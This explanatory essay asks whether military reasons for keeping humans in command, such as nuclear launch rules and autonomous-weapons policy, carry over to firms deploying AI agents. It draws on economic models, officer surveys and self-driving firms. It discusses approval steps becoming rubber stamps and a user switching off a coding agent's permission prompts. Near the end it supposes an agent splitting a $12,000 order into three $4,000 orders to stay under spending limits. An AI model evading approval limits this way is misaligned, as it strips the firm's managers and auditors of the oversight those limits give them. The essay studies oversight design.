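# Military command culture and commercial cost-cutting as reasons to keep or remove human decision-makers

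## The military precedent and why its causes matter

Armed forces have kept people in charge of some decisions that machines could make, above all the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Researchers who want to limit the autonomy of AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money) have cited this military experience in support. The strength of that support depends on why armed forces kept people in charge and whether the businesses now deploying AI agents have the same reasons.

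In August 2009, a platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Its leader had radio intercepts, sniper reports and confirmation from a machine-gun team, all of them consistent, and he authorized his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the platoon leader, Ramos (2026), recalls that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

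*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents inside companies, has an approval step for cases such as an agent preparing a large payment. The software suspends the payment, and a manager approves or rejects it. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the software stops the payment or keeps it waiting, depending on the firm's settings. A mistake would lose money but probably wouldn't injure anyone. The firm also pays for the manager's time, and would save that expense by removing the step.

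### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials call the decision process in such arrangements a "loop", and describe a person as in, on or out of it. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. A human is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop the action. The manager above is in the loop, but would be on the loop if the agent paid at once and the manager could only watch a screen and press a stop button.

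In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told US senators that the military had to move from having humans "in the loop" to having them "on the loop" in some of its systems, because otherwise it could not decide fast enough.

However, which label applies depends on where one draws the loop. Partly for this reason, *The End of the Loop*, by a US Army lawyer (DiNapoli, 2026), argues that the Pentagon should give the labels up. Its example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, but the same driver is on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. An essay in the magazine Providence makes the same point with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a hostile aircraft on radar and releases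 the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar and calculates how to intercept the target. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to shoot but out of it for the choice of course.

DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. Someone who studies a target for an hour and someone who presses a button without looking are both "in the loop."

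Both complaints are fair, but they don't make the terms useless. They mean that "human in the loop" tells readers little until someone specifies which decision the person approves. A firm's software purchasing agent might choose the supplier, settle the price and fill in the order, then wait for a manager's approval before transferring the money. The firm could truthfully advertise a human in the loop, even though software had made nearly every important choice.

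### Authority, approval and accountability

Talk of keeping humans "in charge" conflates authority, approval and accountability, which different people can hold. Authority is the right to decide whether, and on what terms, a kind of action may happen at all. Approval is permission for one particular action. Accountability means having to answer afterwards if the action was wrong. On the ridge in 2009, Ramos held all three. He had authority as platoon commander, he approved the shooting, and he answered for it within moments.

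A person can be responsible for a strike without having approved the specific target. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, gave the example of a radar-seeking missile in an interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires the missile, which travels some distance before it switches on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch or checks whether the radar is on the roof of a school. Yet Horowitz holds that US and international law require human responsibility for the use of force with any weapon, even a bow and arrow. The pilot has the authority to launch and must answer for the result, despite never having approved that particular radar as a target. Many governments and scholars seem content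 with this arrangement. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a study of AI agents in warfare, finds growing agreement that people can exercise the necessary judgment before they deploy a weapon, which leaves room even for lethal autonomous weapons.

An approval step can also remain after authority and accountability have moved to other people. A junior employee who clicks "approve" on an agent's payments may have no real power to refuse them and may never hear about the ones that went wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approvals at banks and similar firms are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the written policy states. It therefore calls for evidence that the review is effective, such as how often reviewers reject or edit proposals and whether they notice materially wrong ones planted by testers.

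Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe whether a person must approve a machine's actions or can interrupt them. They don't specify who had the authority to put the machine into use or who is accountable for what it does. An army could therefore take the person out of the loop for each target and still have an officer who authorized the machine's use and could face a court martial for it. A firm could also have an employee approve every payment without giving anyone that authority or accountability.

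### The military precedents

Nuclear launch is the stricter precedent. The United States has committed to keeping a human in the loop for informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and reaffirmed this in May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan have made similar statements. These states have not agreed on definitions or a way to enforce their declarations, though hardware supports human control in some cases. For example, permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon until someone enters a code.

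US policy requires less for other weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard applies even to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that President Trump told the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive.

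The US rule for nuclear weapons is easy to confuse with the policy for other weapons. The essay in Providence complains that defence officials keep reassuring audiences that US policy always requires a human in the loop, when it requires one only for nuclear weapons. Anyone who cites "the military precedent" for AI agents ought to specify which policy they mean, since the nuclear rule requires a person to act every time, while the other can allow a machine to pick its own targets.

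### Proposals to cap the autonomy of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which tool to run and with what inputs, then whether to continue or stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They oppose developing agents at this level, which they describe as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents already routinely write and run code, so whether the proposal covers them depends on what counts as a predefined constraint.

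The paper's main argument does not depend on the military precedent. It examines how an agent's growing autonomy affects values such as privacy, security and efficiency. Some risks grow with each increase in autonomy, because users who give up more control can catch fewer problems. Some benefits grow too, but the paper finds no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, so it favors systems over which people keep some control.

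Mitchell and colleagues discuss the military in their conclusion, where they describe a false alarm that they date to 1980. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, command posts prepared for war, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. This is a good example of people catching a machine's mistake. It is a weaker example of the danger of "ceding human control", which is the lesson Mitchell and colleagues draw, because the computers could raise an alarm but could not launch anything, so nobody had ceded control. The episode also doesn't explain why people were in that position to begin with.

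*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) discusses weapons policy directly. It defines an AI system as fully autonomous when the system can develop its own objectives and no responsible human oversees it, which is a different line from the one about code. The paper cites the idea of "meaningful human control" over weapons, which, as the paper uses it, includes the power to suspend an attack. It also cites an open letter in which more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on weapons beyond such control. It aligns its position with that of the lawyer Christof Heyns, who argued in 2017 that meaningful human control should guide the use of AI generally. The paper therefore explicitly connects weapons to AI at large, but it does so through a demand that campaigners made of governments. Evidence that armies could have automated a decision and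 chose not to would be separate and stronger, and is the kind that the word "precedent" suggests.

Other schemes classify agents by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, while a consultant offers expertise and preferences as the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor. A rule that no agent may go past the approver level would be the closest business equivalent of the nuclear rule. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how the approver level could avoid "meaningless approvals".

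*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers an alternative to a fixed ceiling. It notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It would place human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and would let firms relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This looks more like how armies acquire ordinary weapons than like nuclear policy. Horowitz's test for an autonomous weapon is whether it works at least as well as existing weapons, whereas the nuclear declarations contain no promise to reduce human control once the software improves.

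### When a precedent transfers

Applying the military precedent to firms means inferring that what held in armies will hold in firms because the same causes are present. Anyone who makes this inference has to show that something led armies to keep people in charge when they could have replaced them, and that the same thing influences firms. It is easy to overlook whether armies had that choice. If an army kept a person at the controls because no machine could do the job, it exercised no restraint, so there is no precedent to apply to firms.

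Militaries can keep a human decision-maker for different reasons. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. In practice, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the operator has had to make the final call on whether to attack, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security attributes this kind of restraint to military choice, but adds that such policies often stem from remaining technical limits, such as the risk of hacking or of striking the wrong target. Suppose two armies both insist on the operator's final call, one because it believes a person should decide whom to kill and the other because it doesn't trust the software to tell a tank from a tractor. The two would look the same until the software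 improved. The second army would then have no reason to keep its operator, while the first army's reason would be unchanged. A firm that keeps a manager in the loop only because its agent still makes errors is like the second army, so the first army's conduct doesn't help predict what the firm will do.

The reasons a restraint is wise can differ from the reasons an institution adopts it. The false alarm that Mitchell and colleagues describe gives anyone whose machines can fail badly a reason to have people check them. But institutions often ignore good reasons. A firm might run the same kind of risk as an air force and still remove the checkers if somebody else would bear most of the loss. Motive therefore matters as much as danger in predicting what firms will do and in writing rules they will follow.

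Even if the military's reasons for keeping people in command don't apply to firms, firms may keep people in charge for other reasons. A legislature may supply a reason where the market gives none, as the EU did when it wrote human oversight into its AI Act. In such cases, the military precedent would not explain why people stayed in the loop. The outcome also depends on how much firms would gain by removing people, since a larger gain may take a stronger reason to outweigh it.

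The interview with Horowitz gives a small example of each side. He argued that commanders have a strong incentive to get autonomous weapons right because their own lives depend on weapons that work. Schneider, the podcast's host, then described using Claude Code, a coding agent that kept asking him for permission to act. He grew tired of approving its requests, looked up how to stop them, and turned on a setting that accepts them all. He said that everything had gone fine so far and that the work took less time. His experience is little evidence about firms, but any employer would understand removing a person from the process to save time.

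The objection to the military precedent is that commanders wanted control, accountability and predictability for their own sake, whereas firms gain directly from taking paid people out of decisions, so firms will not show the same restraint. One reply is that firms also have reasons to keep people in charge, because an agent's mistakes can lose them money and customers and expose them to lawsuits. Another is that armies have faced stronger pressure than firms to remove people, since an enemy that decides faster can destroy them, so a restraint that held under that pressure should be easier to keep in commerce.

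## The case that the precedent does not carry over to firms

The objection combines two claims. Officers and military lawyers say that commanders want to control their weapons and must answer for what those weapons do. Economists say that an organization will hand a decision to a machine once the machine serves it better, on balance, than a person. No writer cited here makes both claims, but the strongest form of the objection uses both. It is that armies kept people in charge because of their command culture (the habits and values by which officers give orders, delegate and answer for results), and that firms have no such culture to hold them back.

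### What commanders want

A commander's plan usually depends on several units carrying out their orders on time. If artillery is ordered to shell a hill until noon and infantry to climb it afterwards, a battery that decides for itself to keep firing will kill the infantry. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, write in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, "No responsible commander wants a weapon system that he or she cannot control". Neither writes as a serving officer, and their reason is legal. They hold that a commander who cannot switch a weapon off cannot be responsible for what it does. They still expect states to take people out of the loop if national survival depends on it.

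Control in this sense doesn't require the commander to approve every act. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described command since antiquity as a search for certainty, about one's own forces as well as the enemy's, but concluded that armies tended to do better when they let subordinates act on their own within a plan than when they tried to direct everything from the top. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, likewise describe commanders who expect subordinates to show initiative while staying coordinated around common goals.

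A machine might satisfy an officer's wish for control better than a lieutenant would. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if a commander can specify in advance what to do in each situation, automation moves decisions to the top of the organization, because one order covers many cases and the machines carry it out as given. This weakens the objection, because an officer who loves control has a reason to keep people only as long as the machine might deviate from orders.

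Predictability matters because a weapon that hits friendly forces is worse than useless. Ramos, the former platoon leader whose men fired on the wrong location in 2009, thinks AI that compared his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still not let a machine make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. His case for human control therefore rests mainly on the limits of machines in a crowded street, which he doubts more data or computing power will fix.

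Armies also tolerate more error than the objection implies. The political scientist Jon Lindsay observes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that bombs miss and civilians die in every war, and that most commanders accept some error as part of fighting. They tolerate much less in nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

Accountability is more personal in the military than in firms. An officer answers for decisions by name, as Ramos did. Lindsay notes that commanders press their subordinates to explain and justify decisions, and that a controversial decision can end in a court martial. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, adds that if a country lost a war after following a machine's advice, the leaders who adopted the advice could face anything from censure to removal from command. This gives officers a reason to check the machine's advice, but also a reason to protect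 themselves from blame. Lushenko suggests that approval from political authorities may help protect commanders when mistakes happen. Employees of firms also want to avoid blame, which is a different motive from valuing accountability for its own sake.

### Surveys of officers

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, tested officers' attitudes more systematically. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States will draw its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated how much they trusted it. Software randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its accuracy, its autonomy and how many civilians died, so that Lushenko could estimate each feature's effect separately. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute,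 he reported a sample of nearly one hundred officers and over eight hundred ratings, and warned that it doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. The table gives some of the effects Lushenko estimated.

| Change in the imaginary technology | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
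| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |

Because autonomy varied independently of accuracy and casualties, the 0.09 penalty is the best available hint that officers value control itself, but it is a weak one. The penalty for civilian deaths was more than three times as large. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than systems with shared control, which would be surprising if they valued control itself. Lushenko defined trust in terms of whether a technology will perform as expected, so some officers may have trusted autonomous systems less because they suspected hidden errors, despite the precision given in the description.

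The officers' written comments differ on whether greater accuracy could overcome their objections. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which sounds like a value that no improvement in accuracy could outweigh. Another wanted accuracy above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". That officer minded losing the accountable human but would accept it at that level of accuracy.

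Younger people may require less of the technology before they accept it. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly five hundred cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. He reported for the Modern War Institute that they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The cadets may grow warier with experience. If they don't, we can infer little about the army of 2045 from the reluctance of today's colonels.

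An older survey found that troops preferred a human presence, and capability alone didn't seem to explain why. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports on about 450 US troops who direct or observe air strikes from the ground, surveyed in 2014 and early 2015. Many preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board to a drone, including 63 percent in certain scenarios, according to a figure quoted by the critics Jon Askonas and Colby Howard in War on the Rocks. Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. They looked for signs that experience turned confidence into trust and found only small differences that were not statistically significant. For instance, troops who had spoken more often with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but the difference could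 have been chance.

This survey bears on the objection only indirectly, because people flew those drones remotely. The troops were choosing between two human decision-makers, and preferred the one in the aircraft. Critics also doubted that the preference would last. Askonas and Howard said that troops who worked with drones came to treat them like any other aircraft, and *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted that troops would learn to trust them. A later reply in War on the Rocks warned against basing advice on answers that were already three or four years old.

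None of these surveys shows what an officer would do with a real weapon. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve weapons they distrust. If they do, their distrust does not restrain the army.

### A model of the choice

It helps to separate the value of control from the other reasons for keeping a person. The following inequality is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from the literature. An organization keeps a person in a decision if

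**s·e·r·L + v > w + d**

where, for each decision,

- s is the borne share of loss, meaning the part of the harm from a wrong decision that falls on whoever chose to automate it;
- e is the machine's error rate;
- r is the share of those errors that the person catches;
- L is the loss from one error;
- v is the value the organization places on control itself;
- w is the cost of the person's review;
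- d is the cost of the delay that the review causes.

Multiplying e by r gives the chance that the machine errs and the person catches the error. Multiplying that by L gives the average loss that the review prevents, and multiplying again by s gives the organization's share of that saving.

Most of what commanders say they want belongs in the first term. An unpredictable weapon has a high e, and one that might kill friendly troops has a high L. Accountability raises s, because an officer held responsible by name bears part of the loss. Only v stands for control wanted for its own sake. The cultural version of the objection is that v is large in armies and close to zero in firms. The purely economic version is that v is zero everywhere and firms remove people because s and L are small.

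Economists have studied what determines r. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who each put effort into learning which of several projects is best. The boss has formal authority, the right to decide. A boss who has learned enough picks the project that suits the organization. One who hasn't can do no better than rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate what the paper calls real authority. Bosses who supervise too many things, or who have to decide quickly, rubber-stamp more often. Likewise, an overloaded or hurried reviewer of a machine's proposals has a low r, even with full formal power to refuse them.

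In this model, losing control hurts the boss only because the subordinate may choose a project that is worse for the boss. Aghion and Tirole assume that the boss gets nothing from control itself, so v is zero in the inequality, and they still explain why bosses often keep authority.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model by giving the boss an AI system that investigates at no extra cost. With probability E, it discovers the best option for the organization. The employee may also discover the options, but only with effort, and prefers a slightly different one. The organization decides in advance whether the employee or the AI has the final say, and whichever has it uses the other's findings when its own search fails.

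Suppose E is 60 percent, the employee's favorite option is worth 80 percent as much to the organization as the best one, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to the employee as the employee's own favorite. Under one of Athey and colleagues' simple assumptions about how burdensome effort is, an employee who has the final say works hard enough to succeed 70 percent of the time. If the AI has the final say, this falls to 40 percent, because the employee's work will often make no difference. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". The organization gets 74 percent of the best possible result with the employee in charge and about 73 percent with the AI in charge, so it narrowly prefers the employee.

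When E rises to 90 percent, leaving the employee in charge yields about 85 percent of the best result, while putting the AI in charge yields about 91 percent, even though the employee has nearly stopped looking. Athey and colleagues call a system this good "Replacement AI". In their account, it should hold the authority, and the organization should train it to eventually replace people altogether. This is the clearest form of the economists' half of the objection. In the same model, some firms leave people in charge to keep them attentive, or even choose a less reliable AI for that purpose, but these are responses to an imperfect AI.

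So e and r in the inequality tend to fall together. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors and the reviewer, growing bored, catches half as large a share of them, review prevents only a twentieth of the loss it used to prevent, for the same salary. A firm may then drop a reviewer who still improves its decisions, but not by enough to cover that salary. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reaches a similar theoretical result, in which people delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

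Armies may be able to slow the fall in r by training people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to rely on the algorithm. The study can't show that training caused the difference, and a twelve-minute survey is very different from combat. If training did cause it, a firm could train its reviewers too, but this would raise w.

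The inequality leaves out the mistakes a reviewer adds, and a reviewer who overturns enough correct decisions does more harm than good. Kahn and colleagues recall that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### A claims office, a strike and a missile

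Suppose v is zero for everyone, so armies and firms care about exactly the same things. The figures in these examples are invented.

An insurance office uses software to decide claims. The software gets 1 percent of them wrong, each mistake costs $2,000, and a human reviewer would catch half the mistakes. The office bears only 20 percent of the loss, since customers who are wrongly refused bear most of the rest. Review therefore saves the office 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $2 per claim. Review costs $5 per claim, so the office drops it, even though it causes no costly delay. When everyone's losses are counted, review would have saved $10 per claim, twice what it cost.

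Suppose an air force uses software to propose strikes. The software makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of them, a reviewer would catch half of those mistakes, and each mistake costs $100 million in lives, lost allies and a longer war. If the air force's own side bears all of that cost, review saves an average of $50,000 per strike (0.001 × 0.5 × $100 million). Review costs $500 per strike, and the target will not move in the meantime, so the air force would keep the reviewer even if it placed no value on control.

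The assumption that the air force bears all the loss from a wrong strike overstates its share, because foreign civilians suffer much of the harm. But this hardly matters here, because the reviewer would still be worth his cost if the air force bore only 1 percent of the loss.

In the navy's case, a missile approaches a warship worth $2 billion. Waiting for a person to approve the defensive fire adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing the ship, an expected cost of $40 million. If errors are as common, as costly and as easy to catch as in the air force's strikes, review saves only $50,000. Review would be worth the wait only if each error cost about $80 billion or the captain valued control at nearly $40 million per missile. Even a navy would therefore automate this decision, and air-defence weapons are a natural place to check whether real navies did.

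These examples weaken the cultural explanation. The stakes alone were enough reason for the air force to keep its reviewer, so the decision need not reflect an officer's love of control. Evidence of v would have to come from armies that kept people where the drawbacks of review outweighed its benefits. In the strike example, the benefits are far greater than the drawbacks.

The objection does not depend on v, however. The claims office removes its reviewer because each mistake is fairly cheap and customers bear most of the loss, and learning about the air force's conduct would change neither fact. With the other figures unchanged, the office would keep its reviewer if it bore more than half of the loss. But even if it bore the whole loss, it would drop the reviewer once the software's error rate fell below 0.5 percent. By then this would also be the right choice for its customers, since the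 review would cost more than the harm it prevented.

The calculation depends more on the decision than on who makes it. A bank whose software could lose $100 million of the bank's own money on a single transfer is in the air force's position, whatever the bank's culture, while an army ordering boots is in a position closer to that of the claims office.

### Poor data and disputed goals

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) offer a different explanation of why people still make decisions in war, which does not depend on a love of control or an unusual share of the losses. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to sacrifice for them. Lindsay illustrates the difference with a weather forecast.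 Software can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction, which makes the things needed to use it, good data and clear judgment, more valuable. Both are scarce in war, because the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, and allies, generals and politicians disagree about what the war is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the division of labor between humans and machines to follow from this scarcity.

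| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do best, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do best, as in strategy and command |

Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favorable to machine learning. They include plenty of past examples, clear feedback on success, a task that changes slowly, and no need to explain each decision in detail. He finds nearly all of the conditions hard to meet in war, with tolerance for error the main exception. Each war is different, goals shift, the enemy adapts, and commanders want explanations.

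His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a largely automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on it and published his reasons in 1985. The programmers would have had to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and Parnas noted that the military flew programmers to ships by helicopter to do this. A war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas's objection would have held even if all the generals had been eager to hand over control.

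When data are sparse, e in the inequality is high, or nobody can estimate it before the fighting starts. Disputed goals are worse, because if an army's leaders can't agree on whether a strike that killed a militia commander and angered a village succeeded, they can't agree on what counts as an error, and so can't measure how often the machine makes one.

This explanation weakens the cultural one because it accounts for differences inside a single army, where the traditions are shared. It implies that the same army will automate its supply depots and leave strategy to people. The US Army has already replaced people with software elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues report that its 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find targets, needed only about twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had required more than two thousand support staff. Commanders still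 made the decisions. Defenders of the cultural explanation could reply that officers have always cared more about who decides to kill than about who sorts the imagery, and the example can't rule that out.

If armies kept human commanders because no machine could do the job, they never chose people over a capable machine, and their example doesn't show that firms should. Firms also often have advantages that armies lack. A company that pays invoices, for example, has millions of old invoices, a fairly clear idea of a correct payment, and courts to enforce its contracts. Lindsay warns that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to how it will perform in war. If the two settings differ that much, the military's use of human decision-makers is also weak evidence that firms need them.

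One part of the economic argument is out of date. In 2023 Lindsay could describe all the celebrated AI systems as automated prediction and leave judgment to people. An AI agent that compares suppliers, negotiates a price and places the order also weighs outcomes, even if a manager wrote its instructions. As software gets better at handling poor data and disputed goals, those problems will explain less of the human control that armies keep.

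Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning doesn't imply that firms will remove all human decision-makers. Lindsay gives the example of ride-sharing companies, which automated routes and billing but still relied on drivers' judgment in crowded streets. A decision to close a factory or recall a product resembles command more than logistics, since there are few past cases to learn from and the people affected disagree about what matters. But most actions an agent asks approval for, such as a routine payment, a refund or a change to a file, are much closer to logistics.

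## The case that firms also have reasons to keep people in charge

A firm loses money when its software makes expensive mistakes, so it has a reason to control the software even if nobody there values control for its own sake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking the results. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

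### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect firms to keep a human in the loop. They think that when a firm requires human approval for every action, usually either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses business to a competitor with a less safe system. So they agree with the objection that approval steps won't last, but disagree about what firms will replace them with.

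Their alternatives come largely from engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it once it crosses a preset limit. For example, a company could give its purchasing agent a card with a $2,000 limit, let it order only from known suppliers, and make every order cancellable for a day. A manager would see only the orders that the software flagged as unusual, so she would be in the loop for those few and on the loop for the rest.

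The purchasing arrangement is closer to US policy on conventional weapons than to the nuclear rule, so it gives little support to anyone who cites that rule as a precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this comparison, because they leave military AI out of their analysis.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of costly error is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The case supports the claim that poorly controlled AI performs badly, but it also shows that hospitals can install such a tool before anyone discovers how badly it performs, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to demand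 proof of reliability on less important work first. Buyers may eventually abandon software that is too error prone to make business sense, but it can hurt other people before they do.

The argument also weakens as errors become rarer. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900 (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they criticized Google for withholding the code and not defining what counted as human help, but accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no supervision.

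Other forecasters expect a more abrupt change. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless something like this happens. If it does, even a careful firm might find that its reviewers no longer prevent enough errors to justify their salaries.

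### Four self-driving car companies

The essay's main commercial evidence is a comparison of four companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reportedly has a strong safety culture and introduced its cars cautiously. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Waymo had the best safety record, Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had sold its unit. They reached no verdict on Tesla, which critics have often accused of using customers as testers and which faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They think safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

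Four companies are a small sample, and regulators were responsible for much of the outcome. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a ban and recalled its cars after an accident in 2023, then agreed the next year to recall 1,200 more over a braking problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played a "small but helpful role", but also that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* is more pessimistic about the industry, predicting that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless governments regulate them and set clear standards.

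Concern for its reputation can slow a firm down, as fear of regulators can. Semafor attributed Google's slow commercial rollout to the risk of a public backlash, which suggests that a company with a valuable name may hold back before anyone orders it to. But Waymo, the company that took the most care, still built a driverless taxi that removed people from every driving decision, and used its caution to decide when and where the cars were ready. The comparison is therefore good evidence that some firms pay for safety, but little evidence of whether they will pay for human decision-makers.

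### Why a large firm wants predictability

The owner of a small shop can accept an odd decision if it makes money, but executives in a large company answer for thousands of decisions they never see. When profits fall, the board asks the chief executive why, and the chief executive asks the heads of the divisions. Neither the board nor the chief executive would be satisfied to hear that the software chose differently that quarter.

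Many companies set spending limits by rank. A supervisor might approve purchases up to $5,000 and a director up to $100,000, while the largest go to the board. Companies also often have one employee order goods and another approve the payment, so a thief needs an accomplice. Auditors then pick transactions and check whether the right person approved them. In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must also personally certify its financial reports, which gives them a strong interest in knowing how the figures were produced.

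An agent could undermine a firm's spending limits even if every purchase it made was sound. Suppose it splits a $12,000 order into three orders of $4,000 because small orders go through faster. Each order is within the supervisor's limit, but nobody with authority to spend $12,000 has approved the total. A supplier may also hold the firm to a price that its agent accepted, and false answers to customers can damage the firm's reputation whether or not a person wrote them.

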